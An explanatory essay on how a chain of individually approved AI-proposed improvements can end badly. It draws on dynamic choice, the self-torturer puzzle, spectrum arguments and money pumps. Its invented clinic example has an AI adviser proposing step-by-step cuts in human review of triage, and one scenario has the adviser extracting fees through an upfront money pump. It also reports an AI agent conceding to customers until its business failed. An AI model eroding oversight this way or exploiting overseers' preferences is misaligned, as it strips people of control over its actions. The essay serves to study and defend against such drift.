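# Guarding against stepwise value drift when an AI proposes chains of improvements

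## How a series of improvements can end in a worse place

People who use an AI system to improve how they work tend to judge its suggestions one at a time, adopting each one if it looks better than their current arrangement. After many such changes, they can end up with an arrangement they would have rejected immediately if the system had proposed it at the start.

Philosophers and economists have studied the general problem for decades under the name of dynamic choice, mostly with human examples such as smoking or saving for retirement. Chrisoula Andreou's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a series of choices that serves a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well. Lawyers call a similar problem the slippery slope. Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) uses the term for any case in which decision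 A, which you might find appealing, materially raises the chance that others will later take decision B, which you oppose.

AI systems have already drifted in this way on a small scale. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and AI agents, lists 56 of 695 incidents as accumulated behavioural drift, in which an agent moves away from its role or its user's wishes over repeated interactions. The change is rarely visible in any single exchange. In one case Claude, Anthropic's AI model, ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers talked it into one concession after another, until it had set prices to zero, given away stock and bought a live fish, and the business went broke. The harder case is one where the AI proposes the changes and people approve them, instead of the AI agreeing to people's requests as it did here.

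### The terms

The *adviser* is the AI system that proposes changes, and it may also choose their order. The *overseer* is the person or group that accepts or rejects each proposal. The overseer ranks options by a *standard*, the values they hold at a given time, which can change.

A *preference*, in the sense of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), is an individual's or group's comparative evaluation. If the overseers prefer A to B, they rank A higher, but A may not really be better. Likewise, a chain of changes ends in a "worse" place if the overseers' initial standard ranks the end below the start, whether or not it really is worse.

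Preferences are *transitive* if anyone who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. An *improvement chain* is a series of changes in which whoever decides at each step judges the new state better than the one before it.

Transitivity gives a reason to trust chains of improvements. Suppose that one overseer judges every step, keeps the same standard throughout, sees everything that matters about each step, and has transitive preferences. If she prefers state 1 to state 0 and state 2 to state 1, then she prefers state 2 to state 0. The same reasoning applies to a chain of any length, so if she prefers each state to the one before it, the end is better than the start by her own standard. If a chain does end badly, at least one of those four conditions has failed.

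### An invented clinic

In an invented example, a clinic's AI adviser proposes 20 successive changes to triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. At setting 0, before any changes, staff review every decision the triage system makes. Each change reduces review by five percentage points and frees another million dollars a year for treatment. After k changes, at setting k, staff review (100 − 5k) per cent of decisions and the clinic has k million dollars more a year to spend on patients. At setting 20, staff review no decisions.

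Under the clinic's initial standard, setting k is worth

k − k²/10,

where one unit is the good that a million dollars of treatment does in a year. The first term is the money. The second is the harm from triage errors that staff no longer catch. It grows with the square of k because the clinic gives up review of the easy cases first and of the hard ones last.

| Setting | Decisions that staff review | Money freed ($ million a year) | Value under the initial standard | Change from the setting before |
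|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 95% | 1 | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| 5 | 75% | 5 | 2.5 | +0.1 |
| 6 | 70% | 6 | 2.4 | −0.1 |
| 10 | 50% | 10 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 15 | 25% | 15 | −7.5 | −1.9 |
| 20 | 0% | 20 | −20 | −2.9 |

Moving from setting k − 1 to setting k changes the value by (11 − 2k)/10. The first five changes are therefore real improvements, the sixth loses a tenth of a unit, and each later change loses more than the one before. Staff who kept this standard and applied it accurately would need no special policy, because they would accept five proposals, refuse the sixth and stay at a value of 2.5.

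Real clinics are taking steps of this general kind. In one step that seems sensible on its face, Duke Cancer Institute tried out an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line, and the proportion of callers who went straight to a nurse fell by nearly two-thirds. The institute is now extending the agent to its eight sites in North Carolina (Hughes, 2026, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*).

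The harm term in the formula is an assumed value, and research on AI triage does not yet provide a measured one. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies and pooled four that tested AI triage on adults in emergency departments. When the models scored a patient who went on to deteriorate or need critical care and one who did not, they gave the first patient the higher risk score about 87 times in 100. The reviewers warn that this does not establish better outcomes for patients. In an exploratory projection, they estimate that AI triage would lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. A clinic in this position has to estimate the harm, even though it can calculate its savings to the dollar.

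### Four ways to approve every step and regret the end

Volokh observes that slippery slopes would be unlikely if voters and legislators were fully rational, had unlimited time and had single-peaked preferences, which means that each has a favourite position and likes others less the further they are from it. The clinic's initial standard also has a single peak, at setting 5. The staff could reach setting 20 through a series of approvals only if the situation departed from these conditions, which could happen in four ways.

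The staff's preferences may be circular. They prefer the higher of any two neighbouring settings, because a million dollars can treat many patients and five points of review seem to matter little, but they prefer setting 0 to setting 20. The best-known example is the philosopher Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who takes money for each imperceptible rise in an electric current. A formula that gives every setting a number cannot produce circular preferences, so these staff are not ranking settings by k − k²/10. They use one consideration to make the small comparisons and another to make the large one.

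The standard can also move with each step. After some months at setting 5, staff think of 75 per cent review as normal, and setting 10 looks to them much as setting 5 looked at the start. Volokh describes this effect in *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects*. A total handgun ban seems extreme when there is no ban, but less so once small, cheap handguns are banned and a ban on all firearms is among the options. Staff at the clinic approve each step sincerely, and correctly by the standard they hold at the time. Setting 10 scores zero by the initial standard, which nobody there holds by then.

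Even people with a steady standard and consistent preferences can miss small losses. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, discusses acts whose bad effects are insubstantial individually but significant in total. Volokh adds that ignoring a small change can be reasonable when looking into it would take more effort than it seems to be worth. Suppose the clinic's staff see every freed dollar in the accounts but notice only a quarter of the harm that each step does. The step from setting 19 to setting 20 does 3.9 units of harm. They notice 0.975 of a unit, weigh it against one unit of money, and approve the step. All 20 steps pass this test, although anyone who compared setting 0 with setting 20 would see the total harm of 40 units.

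A group of overseers can approve a series of changes that leaves it worse off, even if every member is consistent and attentive, because different majorities can carry different votes. Suppose the adviser bundles its changes into two proposals, the first cutting full review to half and the second cutting half review to none, and that doctors, nurses and managers have one vote each. The doctors like full review best and half review least, because with half review nobody knows who is responsible for a mistake. The nurses like half review best and no review least, and the managers want as little review as possible. Nurses and managers pass the first proposal, then doctors and managers pass the second. Had the adviser proposed going from full review to none in a single step, doctors and nurses would have voted it down.

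The minutes of the clinic's meetings would show much the same long run of approvals in all these cases, but some simple checks would tell the cases apart. One is to ask the staff at setting 20 whether they would rather be back at setting 0. If their standard has moved, they may well say no; otherwise, most of them will say yes. Another is to tell them all the harm that one late step does. People who had merely missed the loss will then refuse that step, while people with circular preferences will still want it. Voting records, if they exist, would show whether the same majority carried each vote.

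These checks matter because a remedy for one failure can be useless against another. Measuring triage errors better helps staff who overlook them, but not staff who have come to care less about them. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a paper on AI systems that update themselves, makes a similar distinction between "evaluator drift", a change in the criteria for judging updates, and the distortion caused by a fixed but biased evaluator.

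A chain of improvements could slip in several ways, but that is poor evidence that a given chain will. Volokh lists six routes by which gun registration might lead to confiscation, among them changed attitudes, neglect of small changes and a shrinking number of gun owners who vote. He finds only two fairly plausible. Registration would make confiscation cheaper, and it might give the police legal grounds to search registered owners' homes. Someone who wants to stop the clinic at setting 0 should likewise explain which routes are plausible there and why.

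### Whether to refuse early steps, and who should do it

The question, then, is whether anyone should refuse early steps that are good in themselves, and if so, who. LaFollette, in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, sets out the argument for refusal in four lines:

1. Action x is permissible on its face.
2. If we do x, a series of small analogous steps will probably lead to circumstances y.
3. Circumstances y are immoral.
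4. So x is probably immoral.

The argument depends mostly on line 2. Everyone at the clinic can agree that the first change is worth 0.9 and that setting 20 is a disaster by the initial standard, yet disagree about whether accepting setting 1 makes setting 20 likely. The staff's ability to draw a line at setting 5 doesn't settle this. Volokh asks whether the people who decide later are likely to draw the line in the same place. He also warns of the opposite mistake, which he calls the slippery slope inefficiency, where enough people fear that A will lead to B to block A, even though nearly everyone agrees that A would do good.

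The overseers can refuse a proposal, or the adviser can decline to make it, and the overseers may disagree among themselves about whose decision it is. Utah has had such a dispute since January 2026, when it began letting an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The pilot also reduces review as renewals accumulate. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note by the law firm Dinsmore, a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that reviewers sample about 10 per cent.

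Utah's Medical Licensing Board urged immediate suspension of the pilot. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the board argued that it is best placed to judge whether a refill meets the standard of care. Utah's Office of AI Policy declined, and the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a good defence of the step then in force, but it does not cover the later drop to physician review of one renewal in ten, which a worried overseer would want to argue about in advance. The state has a natural occasion to reconsider, since the department treats such agreements as 12-month tests under temporarily relaxed rules.

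Overseers have three possible policies. They can judge each step on its own and accept whatever they prefer at that moment. They can accept steps up to a *stopping line*, a point they fix in advance and do not pass, whatever they think when they get there. They can also refuse the first step.

In his essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander imagines someone offering Gandhi, a pacifist, a million dollars for each pill he takes that makes him one per cent less reluctant to murder. Every version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming five per cent more murderous, so if he keeps deciding afresh, he ends up a killer. Refusing the first pill prevents this, but Alexander finds it odd to turn down an almost free million that Gandhi could give to charity. He suggests that Gandhi might do best to swear an oath to stop at five pills, or to give his most valuable possessions to a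 friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth.

At the clinic, judging each change alone yields 2.5 if the staff stay steady and −20 if they slide all the way. Drawing a line at setting 5 yields 2.5 if they respect it. Refusing the first change yields zero regardless of how they behave.

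## Whether preferences that run in a circle can be reasonable

Circular preferences could lead the clinic's staff to setting 20 even if their values never changed. Some philosophers think every step in a chain like this can be a real improvement even though the whole chain is a loss, although the natural response is that the staff have made a mistake somewhere. If these philosophers are right, overseers could correctly judge every proposal to be an improvement and still need to reject one.

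### Quinn's self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man who agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, so close together that he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring ones. At the start of each week he may try out different settings, after which the dial goes back to where it was. He then either stays put or advances by one setting. Each advance pays him $10,000 and is permanent. Settings that are far apart do feel different, and the highest are so painful that he would gladly give up his whole fortune to return to 0.

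Few people wear such devices, but the self-torturer's pattern of preferences is familiar. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (reprinted in 1994) compares him to people who like to eat but also care about their appearance. A smoker may always prefer quitting after one more cigarette to quitting now, but still prefer quitting now to never quitting. Luke Elson of the University of Reading sees the same pattern in climate policy, where any one flight or tax cut makes a negligible difference but all of them together do great damage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments suggest that preferences like these are quite common.

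Whether they are reasonable is a separate matter. The argument that they are goes like this:

1. The man feels no difference between neighbouring settings and gets $10,000 for each advance. So he prefers stopping at 1 to stopping at 0, stopping at 2 to stopping at 1, and so on up to 1,000.
2. He prefers setting 0 with no money to setting 1,000 with $10 million.
3. All of these preferences are reasonable in someone who cares about both money and comfort.
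4. So a reasonable person's preferences can run in a circle.

In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore shows that these preferences lead to a contradiction if the man ought to do whatever best satisfies them, can stop at any setting, and always does what he ought to do. At each setting he ought to advance, because he could then stop at the next one, which he prefers. Since he always does what he ought to do, he will carry on to 1,000. But then his first advance leads to 1,000, which he likes less than 0, so he also ought not to make that advance.

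The contradiction arises because the argument uses two standards for the first advance, what the man could do afterwards and what he will do. The dispute over the clinic's first change is also about whether to judge it by what could follow or by what will follow.

Portmore rejects both ways of judging the step. He argues that nobody ought to do something that they could do only by responding badly to their reasons. Quinn advises the man to pick a stopping point and keep to it. Both leave the man's preferences as they are, but the preferences may be at fault. Voorhoeve and Binmore, in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, point out that under the standard theory of rational choice he should reconsider his preferences, not keep turning the dial.

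### Whether neighbouring settings can all feel the same

The first premise is the easiest to attack. Suppose the wearer, whom Voorhoeve and Binmore call Alice, visits each setting many times and writes down how she feels, from "no discomfort" to "great pain". Two settings feel the same to her if she gives each description equally often at both. If every setting felt the same as the next one up, setting 1,000 would feel the same as setting 0. But setting 1,000 is excruciating, so at least one pair of neighbouring settings must feel different, no matter how small the increments are.

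This holds even if Alice's senses are ordinary. The reading on a meter that shows only whole kilovolts stays the same through most small increases in voltage, but one of those increases eventually moves it from 0 to 1.

The premise may seem so plausible because people imagine comparing neighbouring settings only with each other. Voorhoeve and Binmore describe how this could hide a difference. When Alice switches back and forth between settings 750 and 751, she reports "very great pain" half the time at each. When she comes to them straight from setting 0, she reports it 49 per cent of the time at 750 and 51 per cent at 751.

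A blog post, *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011), suggests comparing neighbouring settings indirectly. If setting 3 feels worse than setting 1 but no worse than setting 2, then setting 2 must be more painful than setting 1, even if nobody could tell by comparing those two directly. One commenter, Joe Rachiele, objected that Quinn's example excludes such cases, because Quinn can always make the increments smaller. But however small the increments are, at least one pair of neighbours must differ in how they compare with some third setting. Suppose none did. Setting 0 feels different from setting 500, so setting 1 would too, and so on up to setting 499. But the man cannot tell setting 499 from setting 500, because they are neighbours.

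Voorhoeve and Binmore follow Arntzenius and McCarthy's *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997) in treating each setting as a sum of money together with the chances of feeling various levels of discomfort. At setting 10, for example, Alice might have $100,000 and feel slight discomfort 18 per cent of the time. At setting 11, she has $110,000 and feels it 19 per cent of the time. She has to decide whether the extra $10,000 is worth spending another one per cent of her life in slight discomfort.

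### Small costs that look like no cost

Erik Carlson revised Quinn's example so that each step makes the person slightly worse off, and she may well decide that $10,000 is worth it. A defender of circular preferences can therefore admit that the steps do harm, and insist that $10,000 outweighs the harm of each one.

This version conflicts with simple arithmetic, provided that each setting has a value of its own. Write v(n) for the value of being at setting n with the money earned so far. Then

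v(1000) − v(0) = [v(1) − v(0)] + [v(2) − v(1)] + … + [v(1000) − v(999)].

If setting 1,000 is worse than setting 0, the left side is negative, so at least one of the brackets on the right must also be negative. The step it represents was a loss, even if it looked like an improvement. Defending the circular preferences therefore requires denying that each setting has a value of its own that determines how it compares with the others.

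Voorhoeve and Binmore explain how Alice could come to misjudge the losing steps. People often simplify a choice by ignoring any respect in which the options are similar. A recruiter might compare three job applicants like this:

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

She ignores differences of one point. If that leaves only one score to compare, she goes by that score. Otherwise she goes by intelligence. X and Y differ by one point in intelligence, so she picks X for his experience. For the same reason she picks Y over Z. But X and Z differ by two points in intelligence, so she picks Z over X, and her preferences run in a circle.

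Alice does the same with pain. Her pain is similar at any two neighbouring settings, so she ignores it in a thousand such comparisons and counts it only when she compares settings that are far apart. Staff at the clinic with circular preferences may be treating review the same way.

This way of choosing saves effort and usually does no harm. The psychologist Amos Tversky used sequences of options like these to get experimental subjects to express circular preferences. When he told them what they had done, they typically thought they had made a mistake, though they did not always know where. Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest that Alice compare each setting with a distant baseline instead of its neighbour. If moving from setting 0 to setting 11 is worth $60,000 to her, and she would pay $50,000 to avoid moving from 0 to 749, then she should prefer 11 to 749.

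Like the clinic's formula, this method gives every setting a number, which rules out circles from the start, so it can't prove that Alice's original preferences were wrong. The stronger evidence against them is that they depended on how someone arranged the options, and that she formed them by ignoring something she cares about. This convincingly explains what is wrong with the self-torturer's preferences, but it is less clear that the explanation applies when nobody overlooks anything.

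### Milder pain for twice as long

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have constructed cases of that kind, which philosophers call spectrum arguments. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, describes one about pain. The first option is one year of excruciating agony. The next is two years of slightly milder pain, then four years of pain slightly milder still, and so on. After 25 doublings, the last option is more than 33 million years of mild discomfort, like that of a hangnail.

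To many people, each option seems worse than the one before, because it lasts twice as long and hurts nearly as much. But many of these people also think the agony is worse than the hangnail. If all these judgements are correct, "better than" is not transitive.

Rachels and Temkin make a bolder claim than Quinn because theirs is about which options are better, not just which ones a person might prefer. Their argument also doesn't depend on imperceptible differences, since anyone can notice that a period of pain has doubled.

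The arithmetic about values still applies if each option has a value of its own. Suppose the badness of a pain is its intensity times its duration, and intensity falls by a tenth at each step. Each option is then 1.8 times as bad as the one before, and the hangnail ends up about 2.4 million times as bad as the agony. There is no circle, but anyone who uses this formula has to give up the judgement that the agony is worse. Suppose instead that any amount of agony is worse than any amount of lesser pain. The agony is then worse than the hangnail, but one of the 25 steps goes from agony to lesser pain, so that step is an improvement.

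Temkin avoids this choice by denying that options always have values of that sort. On what he calls the essentially comparative view, there may be no answer to how good an outcome is on its own, or the answer may not settle how it compares with others. He still accepts some constraints on "better than", such as that if A is better than B, then B is not better than A (Temkin, *Reply to Horta*).

The essentially comparative view allows circles but does not imply them. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, argues that the view is at most a necessary condition for a failure of transitivity, not a sufficient one. Temkin's conclusion therefore still depends on the judgement about each pair, including all 25 pairs of neighbours.

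Derek Parfit had explored a similar chain in 1984, about populations. In an invented version, 100 people each have a welfare of 100. Adding 100 more people with a welfare of 10, whose lives are worth living, seems to make things no worse if this doesn't affect anyone else. Giving all 200 people a welfare of 60 then seems better, since it removes the inequality and raises both the total and the average. But repeating these two moves many times leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit called the claim that this population would be better than the original the Repugnant Conclusion. The puzzle about the first move is now known as the mere addition paradox. According to Pummer (2018), Parfit never used such arguments against transitivity.

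### The comparison with a heap

Many people suspect that spectrum arguments are versions of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* (Thomas, 2021) illustrates the paradox with a line of 1,000 people. The first is 2.5 metres tall, and each is a millimetre shorter than the one before. If a millimetre never makes the difference between tall and not tall, then the last person, at 1.5 metres, is tall. Almost everyone accepts the vagueness of the word "tall" as the explanation for this mistaken conclusion.

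Parfit and Rachels replied that spectrum arguments differ from the paradox of the heap because each step in a spectrum seems to make things better or worse, while each step in the paradox seems to make no difference. Temkin added that a heap at least shrinks towards not being a heap. In a spectrum of pleasures, each option seems better than the one before it, yet the last is not better than the first.

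Thomas answers with a counterexample, in which one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity. In a series of pleasures where each is slightly less intense than the one before and lasts twice as long, each seems to outdo the one before. But the last pleasure is barely noticeable, so it is not ecstatic at all and cannot outdo the first. This looks exactly like a spectrum argument, and the conflict plainly comes from the vagueness of "ecstatic".

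Supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness, explains why every step looks right. It treats a vague claim as true if the claim holds on every acceptable way of making its words precise. Suppose there are 25 steps and 25 acceptable places to draw the line around "ecstatic", one at each step. Each step fails only if we draw the line there, so the claim that it passes holds for 24 of the 25 places and is nearly true. But exactly one step fails wherever we draw the line, so the claim that all 25 steps pass is false for every place.

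Thomas's example shows that the differences Parfit, Rachels and Temkin identified are not enough to rule out vagueness, though he doesn't claim that all spectrum arguments work like this. This matters for anyone who approves proposals one at a time, because judgements that are safe to rely on individually can be unsafe in a series of 25.

Another way to break the circle is to say that some neighbouring options are incommensurable, which means that neither is better and they are not equally good. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) apply a version of this idea to Parfit's populations, arguing that some in the chain are only "almost better" than the ones before them, and that "almost better" is not transitive.

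Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018) conclude in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments* that replies appealing to incommensurability or to vagueness do block the argument but have drawbacks of their own. Thomas raises a different worry about incommensurability. If neither of two neighbours is better, it is hard to see why nearly everyone thinks one of them is.

### Defences of transitivity

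Nebel challenges the spectrum judgements without assuming transitivity. He adds three years of ecstasy to every life in the spectrum of pain, and supposes that this is just enough to make the first life, with its year of agony, neither good nor bad overall. (Readers who think it would take more ecstasy can add more.) The fourth life, with eight years of only slightly milder pain, is surely bad. He relies on one principle, that anything worse than something bad is also bad. Each later life seems worse than the one before, so every life after the fourth is bad, including the last. But the first life seems worse than the last, so it must be bad too, which contradicts the supposition that it is neither good nor bad.

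So anyone who accepts the spectrum judgements has to either reject Nebel's principle or say that nothing is good or bad. Temkin gives an example against principles of this form. A head starts with a full, even covering of hair. Each change makes the covering slightly less even but adds a great many hairs, so that the head seems hairier. Eventually the head has a bald patch six inches across, and Temkin thinks that it then counts as bald even though every change made it hairier.

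Nebel finds this hard to believe, because anything that makes a head hairier should also count towards its being hairy. He also argues that if we gave up the principle for "good" and "bad", someone could want one outcome, prefer a second to it, and yet not want the second, which he thinks is impossible. His argument is not a proof against circles, but anyone who accepts them has to say that a life can be worse than a bad life without being bad.

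Michael Huemer has defended transitivity by combining options. Suppose that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, and imagine three islands with no contact between them. One arrangement puts A, B and C on the islands, in that order, and another puts B, C and A. The first arrangement is better on every island, so it seems better overall. But both arrangements contain one A, one B and one C, so they should be equally good. Temkin could reply that the value of a whole does not depend on its parts in this simple way, but that is harder to accept when the parts do not affect one another.

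On balance, the case for transitivity is stronger. There are good explanations of why a step that makes things worse would look like an improvement, and anyone who defends circular preferences has to give up more than transitivity. The weak point is that nobody has identified which step in the spectrum of pain makes things worse, or convincingly explained why it is that step and not the next.

### Whether an AI should have one complete ranking

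The debate matters for the adviser as well as the overseers, because many AI systems choose by scoring every outcome on a single scale. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not choose this way.

His evidence is a set of impossibility theorems in ethics, many of them due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One theorem refines Parfit's puzzle by combining four principles. Under one of these principles, a population whose members are all equally happy is better than another of the same size if everyone in the first is happier than everyone in the second. Each principle is plausible, but together they rank some populations in a circle, so no complete ranking can satisfy all four.

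Eckersley thinks training the system on human feedback would not solve the problem, because human supervisors' choices between pairs of options already contain the conflict. He proposes that the system should be uncertain instead. It could leave some pairs unranked or give a probability that one option is better than another.

Either approach requires a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the system leaves pairs unranked, it must leave out at least two of the comparisons in a circle, because transitivity would settle a single missing one from the rest. If it uses probabilities, the judgements' chances of being wrong must add up to at least one, because every consistent ranking contradicts at least one judgement in the circle. In a circle of n + 1 judgements, at least one must therefore have a probability of 1/(n + 1) or more of being wrong.

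At the clinic, the circle would contain 21 judgements: that each of the 20 changes is an improvement, and that setting 20 is worse than setting 0. An adviser could, without contradiction, be about 95 per cent confident in each judgement and certain that at least one is wrong. It can therefore be highly confident in each proposal even if the whole chain is a bad idea.

Eckersley's argument does not support Temkin, since every ranking that the system treats as possible is transitive. It also does not show that a complete ranking is impossible. Someone could build one by rejecting one of the principles, and Eckersley notes that Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) does so by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley replies that it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a powerful system while people disagree so much about it. That seems right, but it leaves the system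 without instructions whenever it cannot rank its options. He suggests strategies such as doing nothing, asking a person or choosing at random, and admits that none is ideal.

### What follows for a chain of improvements

If transitivity holds and the overseers' standard has not changed, a chain that ends in a worse place contains at least one step that somebody misjudged. Overseers who can rank any two states could find such a step by first comparing the beginning, the middle and the end. Since the end is worse than the beginning, either the middle is worse than the beginning or the end is worse than the middle. They can keep a half that ends worse than it began and divide it again, until one step remains. Ten rounds are enough for a chain of 1,000 steps.

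The early rounds should be the most reliable, because people's preferences tend to be transitive when the options are far apart. The last few rounds compare options that are close together, and people are likely to ignore small drawbacks again, so the clinic would do better to count triage errors then than to ask staff for their impressions. The search will find a step that made things worse, though not necessarily the first one.

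If the cause is vagueness, the search will end in a range of settings within which there is no fact about exactly where the losses begin. The overseers will have to choose a point in that range, and a slightly different choice would also be reasonable.

If Temkin is right, all 20 approvals at the clinic could be correct, and better information about each step would not help. The staff would have to judge the chain as a whole, and *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* argues that people can settle which option in a spectrum is best overall whether or not they accept transitivity. If the staff kept following their preferences one pair at a time, someone could exploit them by charging for each step around the circle.

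## Money pumps and what foresight can prevent

Mr S has to choose between three academic jobs. Job A is full professor at $5,000 a year, B is associate professor at $5,500, and C is assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank costs him only $500. But he prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more.

In 1955, Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes invented a job candidate and a department head who demands a bribe each time the candidate swaps one job for another, as Piper recounts in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*. In Gustafsson's retelling in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), each bribe is $20. The candidate pays to swap job A for C, then C for B, then B for A. He ends up back in job A with $60 less, and the cycle can repeat.

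A *money pump* is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what they could have kept for free. A money-pump argument is meant to show that a pattern of preferences is irrational. The premise is that, in some possible situation, otherwise rational people with those preferences would pay in this way even if they knew in advance what choices they would face. The situation need not be likely.

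Someone can run a money pump without malice. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty suggests imagining a kindly ice-cream seller who wants his customers to have the flavour they like and charges only a token fee. An AI adviser could likewise run a money pump while sincerely trying to help.

In a simple version, the department head charges Mr S only one small fee, and A− is job A minus that fee. The argument assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would pay at least a little to get the thing they prefer. So Mr S, who prefers A to B, also prefers A− to B. He prefers A to A−, since he would rather keep his money, and he prefers C to both.

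### How foresight stops the standard pump

In the standard pump, Mr S starts with job A and the department head makes up to three offers:

1. C in exchange for A.
2. If he accepts, B in exchange for C.
3. If he accepts again, A− in exchange for B.

The offers stop as soon as he refuses one. If he judges each offer on its own, he will accept all three and end up with A−.

This doesn't yet show that anything is wrong with his preferences, because he might not have known what was coming. As Rabinowicz points out in *Money Pump with Foresight*, even a fully rational person can lose to an opponent who knows more. The argument therefore has to assume that Mr S knows the whole series of offers in advance.

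Once he knows it, he can use *backward induction*, which means predicting his last choice first and reasoning back from it to the present one:

- At the third offer, he would have B and could swap it for A−. He prefers A−, so he would accept.
- At the second offer, accepting would therefore lead to A−, and refusing would leave him with C. He prefers C, so he would refuse.
- At the first offer, accepting will therefore lead to C, and refusing will leave him with A. He prefers C, so he accepts.

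He swaps once, pays nothing and ends up with a job he prefers to the one he had. The philosopher Frederic Schick pointed out in 1986 that people who see where the offers are heading can refuse to go on. Rabinowicz shows that this holds for standard pumps of any length. Someone who reasons this way knows where the first swap will lead, and makes it only if they prefer that outcome to what they already have.

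The clinic's 20 proposals are a series of this kind if they stop at the first refusal. Suppose the staff's preferences are circular. When two settings are fewer than ten apart, they ignore the loss of review and prefer the higher setting for the money. When two settings are ten or more apart, they care about review and prefer the lower one. If they judge the changes one at a time, they will approve all 20.

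Suppose they see the full list at the start. From setting 11 or above, they would carry on to 20, which is fewer than ten settings away. At setting 10 they would stop, because carrying on would take them ten settings further, to 20. From settings 1 to 9 they would carry on to 10. Accepting the first change would therefore lead to setting 10, which they like less than setting 0, so they refuse the change.

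Foresight has kept them from reaching setting 20. But if the adviser drops the last change, so that the list ends at setting 19, then by the same reasoning they would stop at setting 9. They prefer that to setting 0, so they accept nine changes. Whether they accept nine changes or none therefore depends on whether the list includes the change from 19 to 20, which they would never have reached. Looking ahead keeps these staff from ending at a setting they like less than the one they started with, but where they stop has little to do with what is good for patients.

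### Pumps that work on people who look ahead

Mr S can end the standard pump by refusing an offer. Rabinowicz removes that option by making the department head persistent. There are still three rounds, but if Mr S refuses an offer, he gets the same offer in the next round.

In the last round, Mr S would accept whatever swap is on offer. In the second round, he could be holding either C or A:

- If he holds C, accepting leads to B and then to A−, while refusing leads to B. He prefers A−, so he would accept.
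- If he still holds A, accepting leads to C and then to B, while refusing leads to C. He prefers B, so he would accept.

In the first round, accepting therefore leads to A− and refusing leads to B, so he accepts. He makes all three swaps and pays to get back to A, even though he foresaw this outcome. The result holds for any number of rounds.

This argument relies on predictions about what Mr S would do after a choice that would be a mistake by the argument's own standard. Someone who has just made a mistake may not trust himself to avoid the next one. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this weakness with what they call the Upfront Money Pump.

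Mr S again starts with job A. The department head first asks for a small fee to leave him in it for good. If he refuses, the next offer is B in exchange for A, and if he refuses that, the last offer is C in exchange for A. This time, accepting any offer ends the series. Working back from the last offer gives:

| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: C for A | C | A | Takes C |
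| Second: B for A | B | C, because he would take the third offer | Takes B |
| First: pay to keep A | A− | B, because he would take the second offer | Pays |

He pays for job A, although he could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers.

Mr S would have done better here without foresight. If he judged each offer on its own, he would refuse to pay for a job he already has, refuse B because he prefers A, and then take C, which he prefers to A. The three pumps compare as follows:

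| Pump | Where he ends up if he judges each offer on its own | Where he ends up if he uses backward induction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A− | C |
| Repeated offers | A− | A− |
| Upfront | C | A− |

A longer version of the upfront pump would cost Mr S over $1 million if he would always pay one more cent for whichever of two jobs he prefers. The department head first offers him job A at that price, then keeps cycling through the three jobs, asking a cent less with each offer. Mr S would always rather pay the extra cent than wait for the next offer, so he pays the full price at the start.

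The upfront pump also works on longer circles, such as the clinic's. Suppose the adviser asks the staff for a fee to leave full review alone. If they refuse, it proposes setting 20, then 19, and so on down to 1, and the first proposal they accept is final. At the last proposal, they would take setting 1 over setting 0. At the one before, rejecting setting 2 would lead to setting 1, so they would take 2. The same reasoning applies back to the first proposal, where they would take 20 over 19. Refusing the fee therefore leads to setting 20, so they pay to keep what they already had.

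Some philosophers still answer money pumps by appealing to foresight. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, cites two examples of this response, from 2020 and 2022, and explains the upfront pump again in words of one syllable.

### A pump without predictions

Dougherty's own money pump does not rely on backward induction. Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. The seller offers to swap her pint of vanilla and a little money for another pint of strawberry, then a pint of strawberry for one of chocolate, then a pint of chocolate for one of vanilla.

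Each swap gives Jones a pint she likes better than the one she gives up, whatever she does about the other two. Accepting therefore *dominates* refusing, which gives her a reason to accept all three swaps without predicting anything. She ends up with one pint of each flavour, as before, but less money.

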